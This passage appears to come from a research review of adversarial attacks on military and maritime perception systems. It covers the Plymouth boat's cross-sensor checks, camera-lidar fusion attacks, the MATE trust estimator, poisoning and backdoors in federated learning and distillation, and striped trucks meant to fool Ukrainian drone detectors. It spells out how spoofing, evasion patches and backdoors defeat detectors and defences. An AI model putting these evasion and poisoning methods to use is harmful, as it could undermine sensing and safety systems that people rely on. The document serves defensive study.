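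There seems to be little public evidence from tests of a real imaging radar on a real vehicle altered to fool a classifier. The 69.1% result comes from simulation, and altering recorded images skips the step that is hardest for an attacker. Radar attacks have therefore not yet been tested outdoors, even on the small scale that Du's and Hartnett's teams used for printed patterns.

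## Experiments with camera, radar and ship-transponder data collected at sea

The tests on aerial photographs and radar images attacked one sensor at a time. Researchers at the University of Plymouth have worked with an uncrewed boat that carries a camera, a radar and a receiver for ships' transponder signals. In *Preventing Adversarial AI Attacks Against Autonomous Situational Awareness*, Walter, Barrett and Tam (2025) compared plain detectors with a system that checks each detector's output against the others before an operator sees it.

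The university operates the boat, Bauza, as an experimental platform. Bauza also supports the Royal Navy's anti-submarine warfare by lowering instruments into the water. An operator ashore normally controls it over a satellite link. *A Red Teaming Framework for Securing AI in Maritime Autonomous Systems* (Walter, Barrett and Tam, 2023) describes the software that takes over when the link fails. The boat then continues its mission unless its camera detector finds any object, in which case it stops and waits. An attack that makes the detector report a nonexistent object can therefore halt the boat, while one that hides a real object can lead to a collision.

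### Three inputs and three checks

The third input, the Automatic Identification System (AIS), is a radio system through which ships broadcast their identity, position and dimensions. A camera or radar observes the ship itself, but an AIS receiver only reports what someone transmitted, and the protocol has no security. Inventing a ship is therefore easy on AIS but much harder on radar, where something has to produce a suitable echo.

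The team recorded its data on a test range off Plymouth on several days between 2022 and 2024. Each input has its own detector, a small version of YOLOv8 that the team retrained on that kind of contact. The radar and AIS data are recordings of the navigation screen, so their detectors find echoes and ship symbols in images of the screen, not in the raw signals. The system then makes three checks.

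- **Do the sensors agree?** A ship that broadcasts AIS within radar range should also appear on the radar.
- **Do the positions match?** The system converts a position on the radar screen into a position in the camera image. The conversion is imprecise, so a near match counts for more than a distant one and no exact match is necessary.
- **Do the sizes match?** A small classifier compares the dimensions in the AIS message with the size of the radar echo. This check is meant to catch a false oil tanker that an attacker has placed on top of a real buoy.

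All this takes time. The checked system needed 0.28 seconds per image on average, compared with 0.10 for the plain detectors.

### One false contact, step by step

Each check adds a fixed amount to the detector's confidence if the contact passes and subtracts the same amount if it fails:

final score = C + d₁s₁ + d₂s₂ + d₃s₃

Here C is the original confidence, each d is an amount the developer chooses, and each s is +1 for a pass or −1 for a failure. The system sets any result below 0 to 0 and any result above 1 to 1.

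Suppose each failed check lowers the score by 0.3, an example value from the paper. An attacker broadcasts a tanker's AIS signal for a patch of empty water, and the AIS detector reports a ship with a confidence of 0.74. The radar shows nothing there, so the score falls to 0.44. It falls to 0.14 because no position matches, and then to −0.16 because there is no echo to compare with the tanker's length, and this negative score is raised to 0.

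The attacker does better by placing the same false tanker on a buoy. The buoy's echo satisfies the first two checks and raises the score to 1. The failed size check then lowers it only to 0.7, close to its starting value. To bring the score below 0.3, the detectors' usual threshold, the penalty for a size mismatch would have to exceed 0.7. The paper allows heavier penalties for some failures than for others, so a developer could set this one high enough. But the paper also gives a second version of the formula, which limits the score only once, at the end. If each check changed the score by 0.3, the false tanker would then get the maximum score of 1.

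The rule also gives low scores to real vessels that only one sensor detects. A wooden fishing boat with no transponder and a faint radar echo might get 0.6 from the camera detector. It would then fail all three checks and end at 0, the same score as the tanker on empty water. Walter's team intends to penalise a missing match only where one should exist, but the formula has no neutral value for a check that doesn't apply. Deciding whether a vessel should appear on radar also requires some idea of what it is, which the operator is still trying to find out. The system does keep low-scoring contacts on the screen, so an operator can still investigate them.

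### The four experiments

Walter and colleagues measured squared error. For each contact, they squared the difference between its score and the truth (1 for a real contact, 0 for a false one), then averaged the results. Lower is better, and a system that gave every contact a score of 0.5 would have an error of 0.25.

| Test | Plain detectors | With the three checks | Other defences |
|---|---|---|---|
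| No attack | 0.171 | 0.121 | |
| Altered images | 0.499 | 0.323 | 0.195 (image compression) |
| False camera contacts | 0.254 | 0.000 | 0.199 (adversarial training) |
| One spoofed contact | 0.513 | 0.000 | |
| Three spoofed contacts | 0.645 | 0.514 | |
| Five spoofed contacts | 0.622 | 0.444 | |

The test without an attack used 300 scenes in which every contact was real. The checks raised the average score from 0.62 to 0.75, but the gap between the largest and smallest errors also grew, from 0.62 to 0.77. An error can't be less than 0, so the largest was at least 0.77, which means at least one real contact ended with a score of 0.23 or lower. The paper concludes that the checks did not reduce detection accuracy. That fits the average, but at least one real contact fell below the detection threshold, and the published figures don't show how many others did.

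In the second experiment, the attack altered the pixels of the input image to create false radar and AIS contacts. It worked by trial and error, using only the detectors' scores. The checks cut the error by 35%, and JPEG compression cut it by 61%. Neither defence was good enough, because the median false contact still scored above the threshold, at 0.46 with the checks and 0.40 with compression.

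Walter and colleagues object that compression helps only against this kind of attack, gives less consistent results and may erase small, distant vessels. The objections are reasonable, and the last could matter a great deal at sea, but the experiments did not measure how many real vessels compression would erase. Walter and colleagues also suggest that the two defences could work together, but they did not test this.

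The checks probably did poorly here because the attack succeeded against both the radar and AIS detectors. The system combines all its inputs into a single image before the detectors process it, so an attacker who can change that image can make two supposedly separate sources agree. This is a common-cause failure in which the sensors were working properly. At least one false contact ended with a score of 0.92 or more.

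In the third experiment, the attacker had full knowledge of the camera detector and used computed patches to make it report vessels that weren't there. The checks reduced the score of every false contact to 0. This result is less impressive than it looks, because each failed check subtracts 0.3. A contact that fails all three loses 0.9, so nearly every contact that only the camera detects will drop to 0, whether it is an adversarial patch or a fishing boat. The result shows that the rule works as designed when the radar has not been tampered with and there is no real object at the contact's position. It provides little evidence of how the rule would treat a patch on a real object.

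The spoofing results fit the paper's account least well. The error rose from 0.000 with one spoofed contact to 0.514 with three, then fell with five. This only partly supports Walter and colleagues' claim that more spoofed contacts improve the system's performance by giving it more information to check. With three spoofed contacts, the checks lowered the average false score only from 0.80 to 0.69. A likely explanation is that a lone false contact has nothing to confirm it, while several false AIS and radar contacts can confirm one another. The published averages don't separate matched contacts from unmatched ones, so this remains a guess. The reported 100% reduction in error applies only to attacks with a single spoofed contact.

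All the attacks in these experiments made nonexistent objects appear, and the error under attack was measured only on these false contacts. A system that gave everything a score of 0 would therefore have had a perfect result in every attack test. The no-attack test would expose such a system, but no test mixed real and false contacts in a way that would show whether the checks can tell them apart.

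### What the checks might do when an attacker hides a vessel

The Plymouth experiments did not test hiding, but the scoring rule suggests what could happen. Suppose a real patrol boat has switched off its AIS, the radar detector gives it a score of 0.7, and the camera detector picks it up too. Passing the first two checks raises its score to 1. It then fails the size check because there is no AIS message, and its score drops back to 0.7.

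Now suppose that a pattern on the hull hides the boat from the camera detector. The radar detector still gives the boat 0.7, but no other sensor confirms the contact, so it fails all three checks and its score drops to 0. Fooling the camera alone is therefore enough to make the system discard the radar's correct detection. The system now behaves like the rule from the theory section that requires agreement before anything goes on the map, which makes it hard for an attacker to conjure a false contact but easy to hide a real one.

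A vessel that keeps its AIS on would fare better, because the radar and AIS contacts would confirm each other, but a crew that wants to hide can turn the transponder off. A separate rule that raised an alert for unexplained radar contacts, instead of lowering a score, would avoid much of this problem but cause more false alarms.

### What happened at sea and what happened on a computer

The 2025 paper describes demonstrations at sea, but the figures in the table come from recorded scenes to which the team added attacks. To spoof radar, the team drew extra contacts into the images, and to spoof AIS, it injected false signals into the boat's system. The recordings contain real waves, glare and clutter, so they are better evidence than a simulated sea. However, they don't show how often an attacker could produce the same false contacts from another vessel.

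The team's 2023 tests offer stronger physical evidence, but for a simpler system with a single camera. The researchers poisoned the detector's training data so that it would mislabel any vessel showing a particular coloured pattern, and displayed the printed pattern on a real vessel. The detector behaved normally until the pattern came into view, then failed immediately, even from a considerable distance. Bright patterns worked from further away than marine camouflage colours, and sheets of up to two metres by one worked from further away than A4 paper. The position of the sun affected the results. Salt and water drops on the camera housing weakened both the attack and ordinary detection.

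Some of this testing took place during a NATO exercise in Portugal. For the more dangerous trials, the team put the same software on a much smaller boat and controlled the throttle manually.

The evasion test was less realistic than the poisoning test, since the researchers applied the patch only digitally. They computed a patch and pasted it onto the wheelhouse of a vessel in an image. The detector had found the unaltered vessel with a confidence of 0.57 but missed the altered one. The researchers consider a printed patch one of the most likely attacks on such a boat because it needs no access to the training data.

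They thought attacks on individual pixels were much less likely, because someone who could alter the camera feed in real time could probably take over the boat's computer by simpler means. The same objection applies to the altered images in the 2025 study, since that attack also requires access to the image before the detectors process it. An earlier paper from Plymouth, *Adversarial AI Testcases for Maritime Autonomous Systems*, also found that attacks had different effects at sea than in the laboratory.

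In one study, a printed pattern used at sea hid a real vessel from a single camera whose detector had been poisoned. The other study tested a three-sensor system against computed attacks that created false vessels. Neither reports a success rate for a printed evasion patch against the three-sensor system.

### Attacks on cameras and lidar together

Researchers on driverless cars have published many more attacks on combined sensors. They usually attack a camera paired with lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses and produces a three-dimensional cloud of points. Even in that field, most work concerns a single sensor. Khan, Islam and Hasan (2026), in *SoK*, reviewed 48 studies of attacks on vehicle perception and found that few covered sensor fusion and that real-world testing was limited.

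An attacker can try to fool both a camera and a lidar with one object. According to *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026), Cao and others were the first to do this physically, in 2021, with 3D-printed objects that escaped all the fusion detectors they tested. In *Adversarial Attacks on Camera-LiDAR Models for 3D Car Detection* (2021), Abdelfattah, Yuan and colleagues placed a single object with a computed shape and texture on the roofs of cars in recorded road scenes. It hid the car more than half the time, and the camera input contributed more to the attack's success than the lidar input did.

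The highest recent success rates come from *Agent-OBJ*, whose object looks like a pedestrian. A language model repeatedly revised the description from which a generator built the pedestrian, guided only by the detectors' confidence scores. The fusion detector missed the final versions 96% of the time, and both it and a separate camera detector missed them 64% of the time. For an ordinary generated pedestrian, these rates were 20% and 1%. Random changes to the description, with the same number of attempts, raised them to only 35% and 14%, so most of the effect came from the guided search. However, the pedestrians existed only in simulation, 5 to 15 metres from the car, in 50 moments from ten recorded drives.

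*Agent-OBJ* also compares its attack with older ones, but the comparison is doubtful. It reports that Cao's attack fooled both detectors in 20.9% of trials and the camera detector in 18.6%, which is impossible if the first figure counts only trials in which both detectors failed.

Other attacks alter the fused result by tampering with only one sensor. In *Fusion is Not Enough*, Cheng, Choi and colleagues (2023) attacked six camera-lidar fusion models, of which they had full knowledge, by changing only the camera images. A computed patch on an object lowered the models' average confidence in that object from 0.728 to 0.156, a drop of 79%, and hardly affected other objects. The same kind of attack cut a camera-only model's confidence by 90%, so adding lidar gave only modest protection.

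The design of the fusion model mattered more when the patch was on the road than when it was on the object. With the patch on the road, two of the six models missed many nearby objects, and their average precision fell from 0.824 to 0.353 and from 0.886 to 0.553. The other four were almost unaffected. Allies with different fusion designs might therefore detect different objects after such an attack, and the disagreement would give them a reason to recheck the scene.

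In Cheng's physical test, the team photographed pedestrians with and without a printed patch and inserted the photographs into 30 recorded scenes. The scenes kept their original lidar data, which came from other people in similar positions. The test was therefore physical only for the camera, since no lidar scanned the patch or the photographed pedestrians. The patch lowered the average confidence from 0.672 to 0.217.

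In *Security Analysis of Camera-LiDAR Fusion Against Black-Box Attacks on Autonomous Vehicles*, Hallyburton, Liu and colleagues (2021) instead attacked only the lidar, by adding false points to its data. When they placed the points without regard to the camera image, the attack's success rate was generally below 5% against three of the four fusion models. The fourth produced many false detections even without an attack.

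They then placed the false points on the line of sight to a real car, in front of it or behind it. A single camera can't measure distance directly, so the real car in its image appears to confirm the false lidar object in the same direction. For nearly every car 15 to 40 metres away, this method could create a false object in all seven detectors in the main test, four of which combined camera and lidar. At 35 metres, it could also hide about half the real cars from all but one of the detectors. These results are best cases for the attacker, because a car counted as vulnerable if any tested number and position of points worked. In a physical trial with a laser device, the team placed false points behind a real car, but it did not fully demonstrate the attack with both the attacker and the target moving.

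The Plymouth position check may have a similar weakness. Suppose Bauza's camera sits two metres above the water and has a 60-degree view across 3,840 pixels. The waterlines of two ships in the same direction, one a kilometre away and the other two, would then be only three or four pixels apart in the image, while a one-degree pitch of the boat shifts the whole image by 64 pixels. A false AIS ship a kilometre behind a real one could therefore match the camera's contact. The radar would show nothing at the false ship's position, so the outcome would depend on whether the system requires a match from one sensor or two. From an allied vessel off to one side, the false ship's reported position would be in a different direction from the real ship, and the water there would be empty.

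## Simulations of networks with a compromised contributor

An allied vessel with a different view can expose a false ship only if the people combining the reports know which vessel to believe. In the tests at sea, the attacker deceived one boat's sensors. In a network, an attacker can also deceive or take over a contributor, and its partners then receive false objects from a source they have approved. Most of the public evidence on this comes from simulated road traffic.

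### What a valid signature proves

Encryption keeps outsiders from reading a message. A digital signature shows that the holder of a particular secret key sent the message and that nobody altered it on the way. Neither shows whether the message is true. An attacker who has taken over country A's drone can also use A's key, so countries B and C receive a correctly signed report of a launcher in an empty clearing.

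An adversarial example can produce the same result without anyone tampering with A's computer, because A signs the detector's mistaken report in good faith. B and C receive the same label, position and signature whether A is lying, has been fooled or has a broken sensor, so they can't tell which is true. They might be able to tell from the original image or the drone's logs, but A may not be free to share them.

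The right response still depends on the cause. An enemy who controls A's drone could falsify anything, so the partners should probably cut it off. A fooled detector is wrong only where the pattern appears, and cutting it off would deprive the partners of all its correct reports.

*Guarded Swarms in the Loop* (2026) describes two recent proposals for drone swarms. Lassfolk and Kari use certificates to admit drones from different coalition members. SHIELD adjusts each drone's trust in the others during the mission and calls in a person after certain events. Certificates show whose drone sent a report, but only something like SHIELD can react when a properly admitted drone starts sending false ones, and SHIELD has so far done this only in simulation.

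### How MATE estimates trust

*Security-Aware Sensor Fusion with MATE* (Hallyburton and Pajic, 2025) presents a complete method, the multi-agent trust estimator (MATE), for judging contributors by what they report. Its "trust" combines competence and integrity, so the method is not designed to distinguish contributors who lie from those who have been deceived.

Each contributor sends a central computer its position, a list of the objects it tracks and an outline of the area it can see. The outline comes from lidar. The farthest laser return in each direction marks roughly where the view ends, because the beam can't pass through a wall or a lorry. Earlier systems often assumed a circular field of view, which would penalise a car for not reporting a pedestrian behind a bus.

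The central computer merges the lists into one picture and compares each contributor's list with it. It treats a reported object as evidence that the object exists, and a contributor's failure to report an object in its field of view as evidence that it doesn't. Evidence from trusted contributors carries more weight. The computer then raises its trust in contributors that report objects that seem real, and lowers its trust in those that report objects that seem false or miss objects that seem real.

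MATE stores the trust in each contributor and each object as a beta distribution, a probability curve between 0 (complete distrust) and 1 (complete trust). Its shape depends on α, the total evidence in favour, and β, the total evidence against. The average trust is α / (α + β), and the curve narrows as evidence accumulates. When no new evidence arrives, the estimate gradually becomes less certain again.

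### One update with numbers

Suppose drones from A, B and C can all see the clearing, and each starts with α = 4 and β = 1, an average trust of 0.80. (The starting values and the penalty below are illustrative.) A reports a launcher, while B and C report nothing. The new object starts at α = 1 and β = 1, an average of 0.50. A's report adds A's trust to the object's α, and the two silences add B's and C's trust to its β:

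α = 1 + 0.8 = 1.8

β = 1 + 0.8 + 0.8 = 2.6

trust in the object = 1.8 / 4.4 = 0.41

A has vouched for an object whose trust is 0.41, so A's α rises by 0.41 and its β by 0.59, each multiplied by 0.96, a confidence that depends on how narrow the object's curve is. A's trust falls from 0.80 to 0.74. The trust of B and C, who were right, also falls, from 0.80 to 0.77, because only 59% of the new evidence is in their favour, which lowers their average.

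Hallyburton and Pajic add a penalty, on the principle that trust should be lost faster than it is earned. If evidence below 0.5 counts five times, the object's β rises to 1 + 5 × 1.6 = 9, and trust in it falls to 1.8 / 10.8 = 0.17. Trust in A drops to 0.45, while trust in B and C rises slightly to 0.81.

A's lower trust limits its influence on the positions of other objects. A tracker normally moves an object's estimated position part of the way towards each new report. Multiplying this movement by A's trust reduces a 50-metre shift towards A's report to about 22 metres. MATE also flags objects with low trust, but keeps tracking them to gather more evidence about the contributors.

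The arithmetic would be the same if the launcher were real and carried a pattern that fooled B's and C's detectors. Trust in A, the only contributor to find it, would drop to 0.45, and B and C would gain trust for missing it. Comparing contributors with one another can catch a deceived minority, but if most of them share a weakness, it lowers trust in those that don't.

The penalty can also help an enemy who hides something from only one contributor. If A and B report a new and real launcher and only C misses it, trust in the launcher is 2.6 / 4.4 = 0.59 without the penalty and 2.6 / 7.6 = 0.34 with it. The same trade-off between hiding and conjuring affected the voting rules, but it is less obvious here.

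### Results in a simulated city

Hallyburton and Pajic tested MATE in the CARLA driving simulator, at city junctions where cars and fixed roadside sensors scanned the traffic with lidar. They generated hundreds of randomised attacks, varying the compromised contributor, the number of false or missing objects and the starting time, and used these attacks to tune MATE's settings. The main results come from three separate cases with four contributors each. The error measure combines the distance between tracked and real positions with penalties for missing and false objects.

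| Compromised contributors | Attack | Share of the added error that MATE removed |
|---|---|---|
| One of four | False objects at fixed positions | 94% |
| Two of four | False objects that wander at random | 76% |
| One of four | Two real objects hidden | Little error to remove |

The 94% figure therefore comes from the easier of the two cases with false objects. In the hiding case, the combined picture hardly changed even without MATE, because the other contributors still reported the hidden objects. MATE quickly lowered its trust in the contributor that had stopped reporting them and kept its trust in the objects high. But the attack began two seconds into the scene, after the objects had built up some trust. A launcher that carried its pattern from the moment it came into view would not have built up that trust.

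Hallyburton and Pajic also report that MATE detects compromised contributors with nearly 90% accuracy. This figure measures how close the estimated trust came to the ideal value, not the share of compromised contributors that MATE caught. An honest contributor with a trust of 0.9 scores 90%, and so does a compromised one with a trust of 0.1. They set the ideal value by the quality of each contributor's object list, not by whether anyone had attacked it, so a contributor with a bad enough natural error would also have counted as one to distrust.

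MATE needs several contributors to look at the same place. If only A can see the clearing, no other contributor can confirm or contradict the launcher it reports, and if the shared area is empty, the contributors learn nothing about one another. Hallyburton and Pajic warn that attackers who agree on the same false object would be harder to catch. They also left out attackers who falsify the field of view. A contributor could try to hide a launcher by claiming that a wall blocked its view, though other contributors' reports might show that the claim is false.

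The central computer has to be trustworthy. In a city one authority might run it, but in a coalition some nation would have to, and the others would have to accept the computer's assessments of their sensors. The data also differ greatly from military data, although US Navy and Air Force research offices helped fund the work. The simulated sensors recorded the same junction ten times a second, whereas allied satellites pass at different times with different instruments. If B's satellite sees nothing twenty minutes after A's report, the launcher may have driven off.

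### When most of the vehicles are hostile

Driverless-car researchers have also studied attacks on vehicles that share what they perceive. The vehicles can exchange lists of detected objects, as in the launcher example, or features, which are the intermediate numbers a detector computes from its sensor data. An attacker can falsify a list by adding or moving an entry, which *From Stealthy Data Fabrication to Unsafe Driving* (2026) calls trivial. To corrupt shared features, the attacker has to compute a change that makes the receiving vehicle's detector fail, much as when altering a photograph.

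Many defences look for agreement between partners. The survey *Multi-Agent Embodied Autonomous Driving (MAEAD)* (2026) describes ROBOSAC, in which a vehicle combines data from random subsets of its partners and compares each result with what it perceives alone. *CP-uniGuard* (2025) also checks partners against the receiving vehicle's own perception, and it doesn't need to know how many are hostile. Because these methods judge partners by what the receiver perceives, they offer little protection if an attacker has fooled the receiver too.

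*All Vehicles Can Lie* (Yu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) dropped that assumption. In its simulated tests, an attacker controlled a coordinated group of one to four of the five vehicles, and the receiver's own sensor data could be among the false inputs. The method compares detected objects with those from the recent past. An ordinary scene changes little from one lidar frame to the next, and the similarity between the two sets of detected objects averages about 0.8, but under attack it rarely exceeds 0.3.

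In each frame, the method splits the vehicles into two groups and combines the data within each. If a group's result resembles the last good frame, every vehicle in it gets a credit. A hostile vehicle spoils the result of any group it joins, so it never gets one. The share of successful checks also indicates the number of hostile vehicles. With k of them, a random group contains none about once in 2ᵏ attempts, so if a quarter of the checks succeed, there are probably two.

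The method identified every hostile vehicle, even when four of the five were hostile, and reached a result within about four frames on average. With two attackers, it wrongly excluded 6% of the honest vehicles. In one set of those tests, the repeated-step attack cut average precision from 80.7 to 17.0 out of 100, and the method restored it to 68.9, compared with 56.4 for a vehicle that ignored all its partners. Across three kinds of attack on the same fusion model, the method recovered 79% to 87% of the lost precision.

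The method doesn't break the limits on how many faulty sources a voting rule can tolerate, because it adds a source that it assumes to be correct, the first frame. It also needs someone to run the checks honestly. Assuming a clean first frame is reasonable when an attacker alters data partway through a drive, but poor for a painted launcher, whose pattern is there from the start. A coalition's images may also be hours apart, so that even a scene nobody has tampered with no longer resembles the previous one.

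Another weakness of the whole-scene comparison is that it should work best against attacks that disrupt the whole picture, whereas an enemy may want to change only one entry. Suppose two frames show the same twenty objects, and the attacker then hides only the launcher. Nineteen objects still match, so the similarity is 19 / 20 = 0.95, well above the ordinary average. *From Stealthy Data Fabrication to Unsafe Driving* addresses this by checking the area around safety-critical objects, because whole-scene checks miss small shifts in position. Larger networks also take longer to judge. In Yu's tests, the estimate took about 100 frames to settle with 15 vehicles and up to 500 with 20.

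### How a tainted contribution spreads through shared learning

A hostile partner can also do damage before any sensor is switched on, by interfering with the training of a shared model. In federated learning, several parties train one model together, usually without pooling their data. *Federated Learning for Coalition Operations* (Verma, Calo and colleagues, 2019) uses the term for two arrangements, illustrated with the United States, the United Kingdom and a partner called Kish. The partners can send their training data to whichever of them has the computers, or each can train a model on its own data and send only the model to a fusion server. Sending models suits a nation whose images would reveal too much about the sensors that took them.

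In the usual form of model sharing, the server sends every partner the same model, each partner trains it a little further, and the server averages the changes. The result is the starting point for the next round, so one partner's contribution ends up in everyone's model.

Averaging alone gives weak protection. With five equal partners, a hostile one can shift a number in the model by 0.1 by sending a change of 0.5, which the server divides by five. If the server caps every partner's change at 0.1, the hostile partner can shift the average by only 0.02 per round, though it may have many rounds to try.

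Verma and colleagues propose that partners accept only contributions of high quality and high value. For training data, one version of their test is whether the number of correct examples goes up. Suppose country A has 1,000 images, 95% of them correctly labelled, and country B offers 500 different ones, 90% correct. Accepting them raises the number of correct examples from 950 to 1,400, so B's images pass. This test is sensible when the errors are accidental. But if 20 of B's images show launchers with a particular mark on the roof and are labelled "fuel tanker", and the rest are labelled correctly, the offer is 96% correct and scores even higher. Verma and colleagues do say that partners need protection against deliberately bad data, but counting correct examples doesn't provide it.

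Other researchers in the DAIS programme built attacks of this kind on shared models. According to DAIS ITA's *Model Poisoning Attacks and Defences in Federated Learning*, an attacker could plant a backdoor that makes the shared model mislabel chosen inputs, while keeping the tampering hard to notice. In *Targeted Poisoning Attacks In Coalition Systems Under Incomplete Model Information*, Chakraborty, Alzantot and colleagues (2019) devised two ways to detect suspicious updates, then optimised the attack against both. The attack evaded them and also defeated methods of combining updates that were designed to tolerate faulty members. Those methods mainly guard against updates that ruin the whole model, whereas a targeted attack leaves most of the model's answers correct.

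The programme's proposed defence keeps only the largest changes in each update and caps their size, which provably limits what an attacker can do. DAIS ITA rates the defence at readiness level 3, meaning a laboratory proof of concept on the usual nine-level scale.

Partners can also exchange models directly, without a server. *Model poisoning attacks against distributed machine learning systems* (Tomsett, Chan and Chakraborty, 2019) extended the work on poisoning to such networks. *Backdoor Attacks in Peer-to-Peer Federated Learning* (2023) later found that attackers who held 5% of the nodes could plant a backdoor without lowering the model's accuracy, if they chose the nodes well. The most damaging nodes were hubs, which exchange updates with many others. The attack was more effective when the attackers also kept honest updates from arriving. In a coalition, the hub would probably be the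 nation with the most data and computers, which an enemy would want to penetrate anyway. The study's defence sets separate limits on the size of the updates a node takes from its neighbours and the size of its own model.

### Can a model pass on harm without failing itself?

In their 2018 paper on coalitions, *Why the Failure?*, Tomsett, Widdicombe and colleagues conjectured that one partner's model could harm another partner's model without being harmed itself. Its owner would have no reason to suspect it, because it would pass every test of its own performance. Later experiments have produced this effect in several ways, but none used military models.

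One way is distillation, in which developers train a small "student" model to imitate a large "teacher". An ally might do this to fit a partner's detector onto a drone. In *Taught Well Learned Ill*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) built image classifiers that gave correct labels even when the attacker's trigger, a chosen visual pattern, was present. Students that learned from these teachers on clean images mislabelled pictures with the trigger. The researchers simulated a student while training the teacher, and adjusted the teacher until the student picked up the backdoor. A simpler method, which started with a backdoor built to survive distillation and masked it by further training, often failed. Ordinary backdoors usually don't survive distillation, so an ally is unlikely to pass on this kind of harm unless somebody designed the teacher for it.

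The attacker can instead poison the images and leave the teacher clean. In *How to Backdoor Image Knowledge Distillation* (2025), the attacker can't alter the teacher but adds a small share of images to the collection from which the student learns. The attacker keeps only images on which the trigger leaves the teacher's answer unchanged. The student acquires a backdoor that the teacher lacks. This fits the conjecture less exactly, because the backdoor comes from the images rather than the teacher, but it may be the more realistic danger for allies who pool images from many sources.

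Merging can turn two harmless models into a harmful one. In *From Purity to Peril*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) prepared models whose triggers worked no better than chance before merging but nearly 100% of the time once the models' parameters were combined. One pair consisted of a satellite image classifier and a traffic sign classifier. Existing detection methods generally failed to identify the models as dangerous before they were merged. However, Wang and colleagues trained the models together, so an enemy would have to tamper with both partners' models or with a supplier that serves both.

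Help Net Security's *This AI model backdoor attack stays hidden until you customize the model* describes BadBone, an attack whose backdoor stays inactive until the recipient adapts the poisoned image model to a new task. After that, the trigger worked close to 99% of the time. Two scanning tools rated all six poisoned models as clean, but a third flagged the larger ones with high probability.

Chen and colleagues advise developers to test every distilled model, even if its teacher has passed a security check. In a coalition, the nation that adapts a partner's model would therefore run the last test, though it may know little about how the partner trained the original.

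## Observations from the war in Ukraine and from official testing

In the experiments described so far, researchers carried out the attacks themselves and could check each result. In Ukraine, the attacker is an army with its own reasons for fooling a detector, and outsiders can check very little. Official testers use real military vehicles and controlled attacks, but much of what they find may stay secret.

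### Striped trucks

At the end of May 2026, photographs of Russian army trucks with bold black-and-white patterns began to circulate online. The Ukrainian outlet UNITED24 Media traces an early sighting to the website Defense Express on 30 May. Two days later, *Russian Trucks Get 'Dazzle' Paint To Throw Off AI-Enabled Drones* (Newdick, 2026) described two makes of heavy truck, Ural and KAMAZ, and two patterns, one of roughly straight zebra stripes and the other of leaf-like swirls. Both patterns cover most of the vehicle, including the wheels and tyres.

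The patterns resemble dazzle camouflage, which the artist Norman Wilkinson devised for British ships in 1917. Dazzle left a ship visible but made it harder for a submarine crew to judge the ship's speed and heading, which they needed to aim a torpedo. A drone that has already found a truck can steer into it, so Newdick assumes the paint is meant to work earlier, while the drone's software is still searching for targets.

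The drone is probably the Hornet, an American-made attack drone that Ukraine has used since the spring of 2026 as part of a campaign against Russian supply vehicles up to 200 kilometres behind the front. RFE/RL, an American-funded broadcaster, reports that the Hornet costs about $6,000 and can make a "choose-and-forget" attack, in which an operator selects an object that the software may have flagged and the drone flies into it. The Russian site www1.ru, in *"Zebra" vs. Hornet UAV* (2026), links the striped KAMAZ to the Hornet's optical systems, but cites only "available information". A Russian military blogger gives the same explanation in Modern Ghana's *Why Russian trucks in Ukraine are covered in ‘zebra’ camouflage* (2026), a repost of a France 24 report. James Patton Rogers, a drone warfare specialist at Cornell University, told France 24 that the aim was "almost certainly to complicate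 drone targeting".

Russian and Ukrainian sources describe the Hornet's independence differently. *Бензовоз снял бой огневой группы с украинским дроном "Марсианин"* (2026), an article in the Russian state newspaper Российская газета, reports that machine vision lets the drone work under jamming and even without a link to its operator. Brave1, a Ukrainian government initiative for military technology, told RFE/RL that a human always authorises the strike. Both statements can be true if the operator approves the target before the link fails.

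Stripes make a truck easier for a person to see, so they can help the crew only if the software has to detect the truck before an operator looks at it. This is the case, for instance, when one operator supervises several drones and looks only at the objects they flag.

Geert De Cubber, who works on autonomous systems at Belgium's military academy, explained to RFE/RL why the paint might work. A detector learns to associate colours, patterns and textures with labels, and pictures of Russian trucks would mostly show dark green paint and perhaps the letter Z. Developers also keep military detectors narrow so that one trained on military buses, for example, doesn't flag school buses. This protects civilians, but it may also make the detector easier to fool with paint.

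Todd Humphreys, an aerospace engineer at the University of Texas at Austin, made the same argument in machine learning terms, saying that the paint pushes the trucks out of distribution. In July, the Radionavigation Lab's *Machine Vision Arms Race Continues in Ukraine* (2026) quoted him as saying that striped trucks are unlikely to appear in training data. Neither expert reported a test on a Hornet or its software.

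Humphreys also expects any one pattern to work only briefly. Developers can retrain the detector on thousands of pictures of striped trucks, and the Russians can then change the pattern. RFE/RL suggests that the swirls may already be such a change, but they appeared within days of the stripes, so two units may have painted their trucks differently.

Retraining also carries a risk. Branka Marijan, a researcher at the Canadian institute Project Ploughshares, warned in the France 24 report that a system trained too heavily on one pattern might flag a logo on a civilian vehicle. Newdick points out that the stripes are a risk for the Russians too, because almost nothing else on the battlefield looks like a striped truck and developers could teach a drone to hunt for stripes.

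Thermal cameras may make the paint irrelevant. Marijan notes that Ukrainian drones reportedly combine ordinary cameras with thermal ones, which detect an engine's heat whatever the colour of the cab. But Nick Reynolds of the British defence institute RUSI said the outcome would depend on how the drone combines the two cameras and on whether the paint reduces the truck's heat signature. As with the voting rules, fooling the ordinary camera is enough only if the software requires both cameras to agree.

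### Looking for an effect

Nobody seems to have published an independent measurement of whether the paint worked. The Russian blogger who explained its purpose thought it unlikely to affect modern algorithms. On 3 June Major Mykola Kolesnyk, who commands a Ukrainian drone regiment, said his crews would hit the vehicles however the Russians painted them, according to UNITED24 Media's *Russia’s “Zebra” Vehicles Are Still Easy Prey for Ukrainian Drones, Commander Says*. Kolesnyk had an obvious interest in dismissing the paint. Even a confirmed strike on a striped truck wouldn't show that the software had recognised it, because an operator could have picked it out by eye.

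By August the colours had changed in at least some places. Petro Andriushchenko, who heads a Ukrainian centre that studies the occupation, said that Russian troops were increasingly painting military vehicles orange, having earlier painted trucks blue. 24 Канал's *Росіяни почали фарбувати військову техніку в інший колір* (2026) describes the paint as a disguise. Plain orange or blue may be meant to make military trucks look civilian, which could fool people as well as software. It may also mean that some units had abandoned stripes, but nobody has published a count of striped or plain-coloured vehicles.

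Hornets were still attacking road traffic months later. In October, Российская газета described dashboard camera footage from a fuel tanker in which a Hornet dives at the escort vehicle ahead and explodes before reaching it, which the newspaper attributed to gunfire. On 3 December, Звезда (2026), a Russian military television channel, showed a Hornet that it said gunners had shot down near the R-280 highway. Paint had evidently not made the roads safe, though it could still have reduced the losses.

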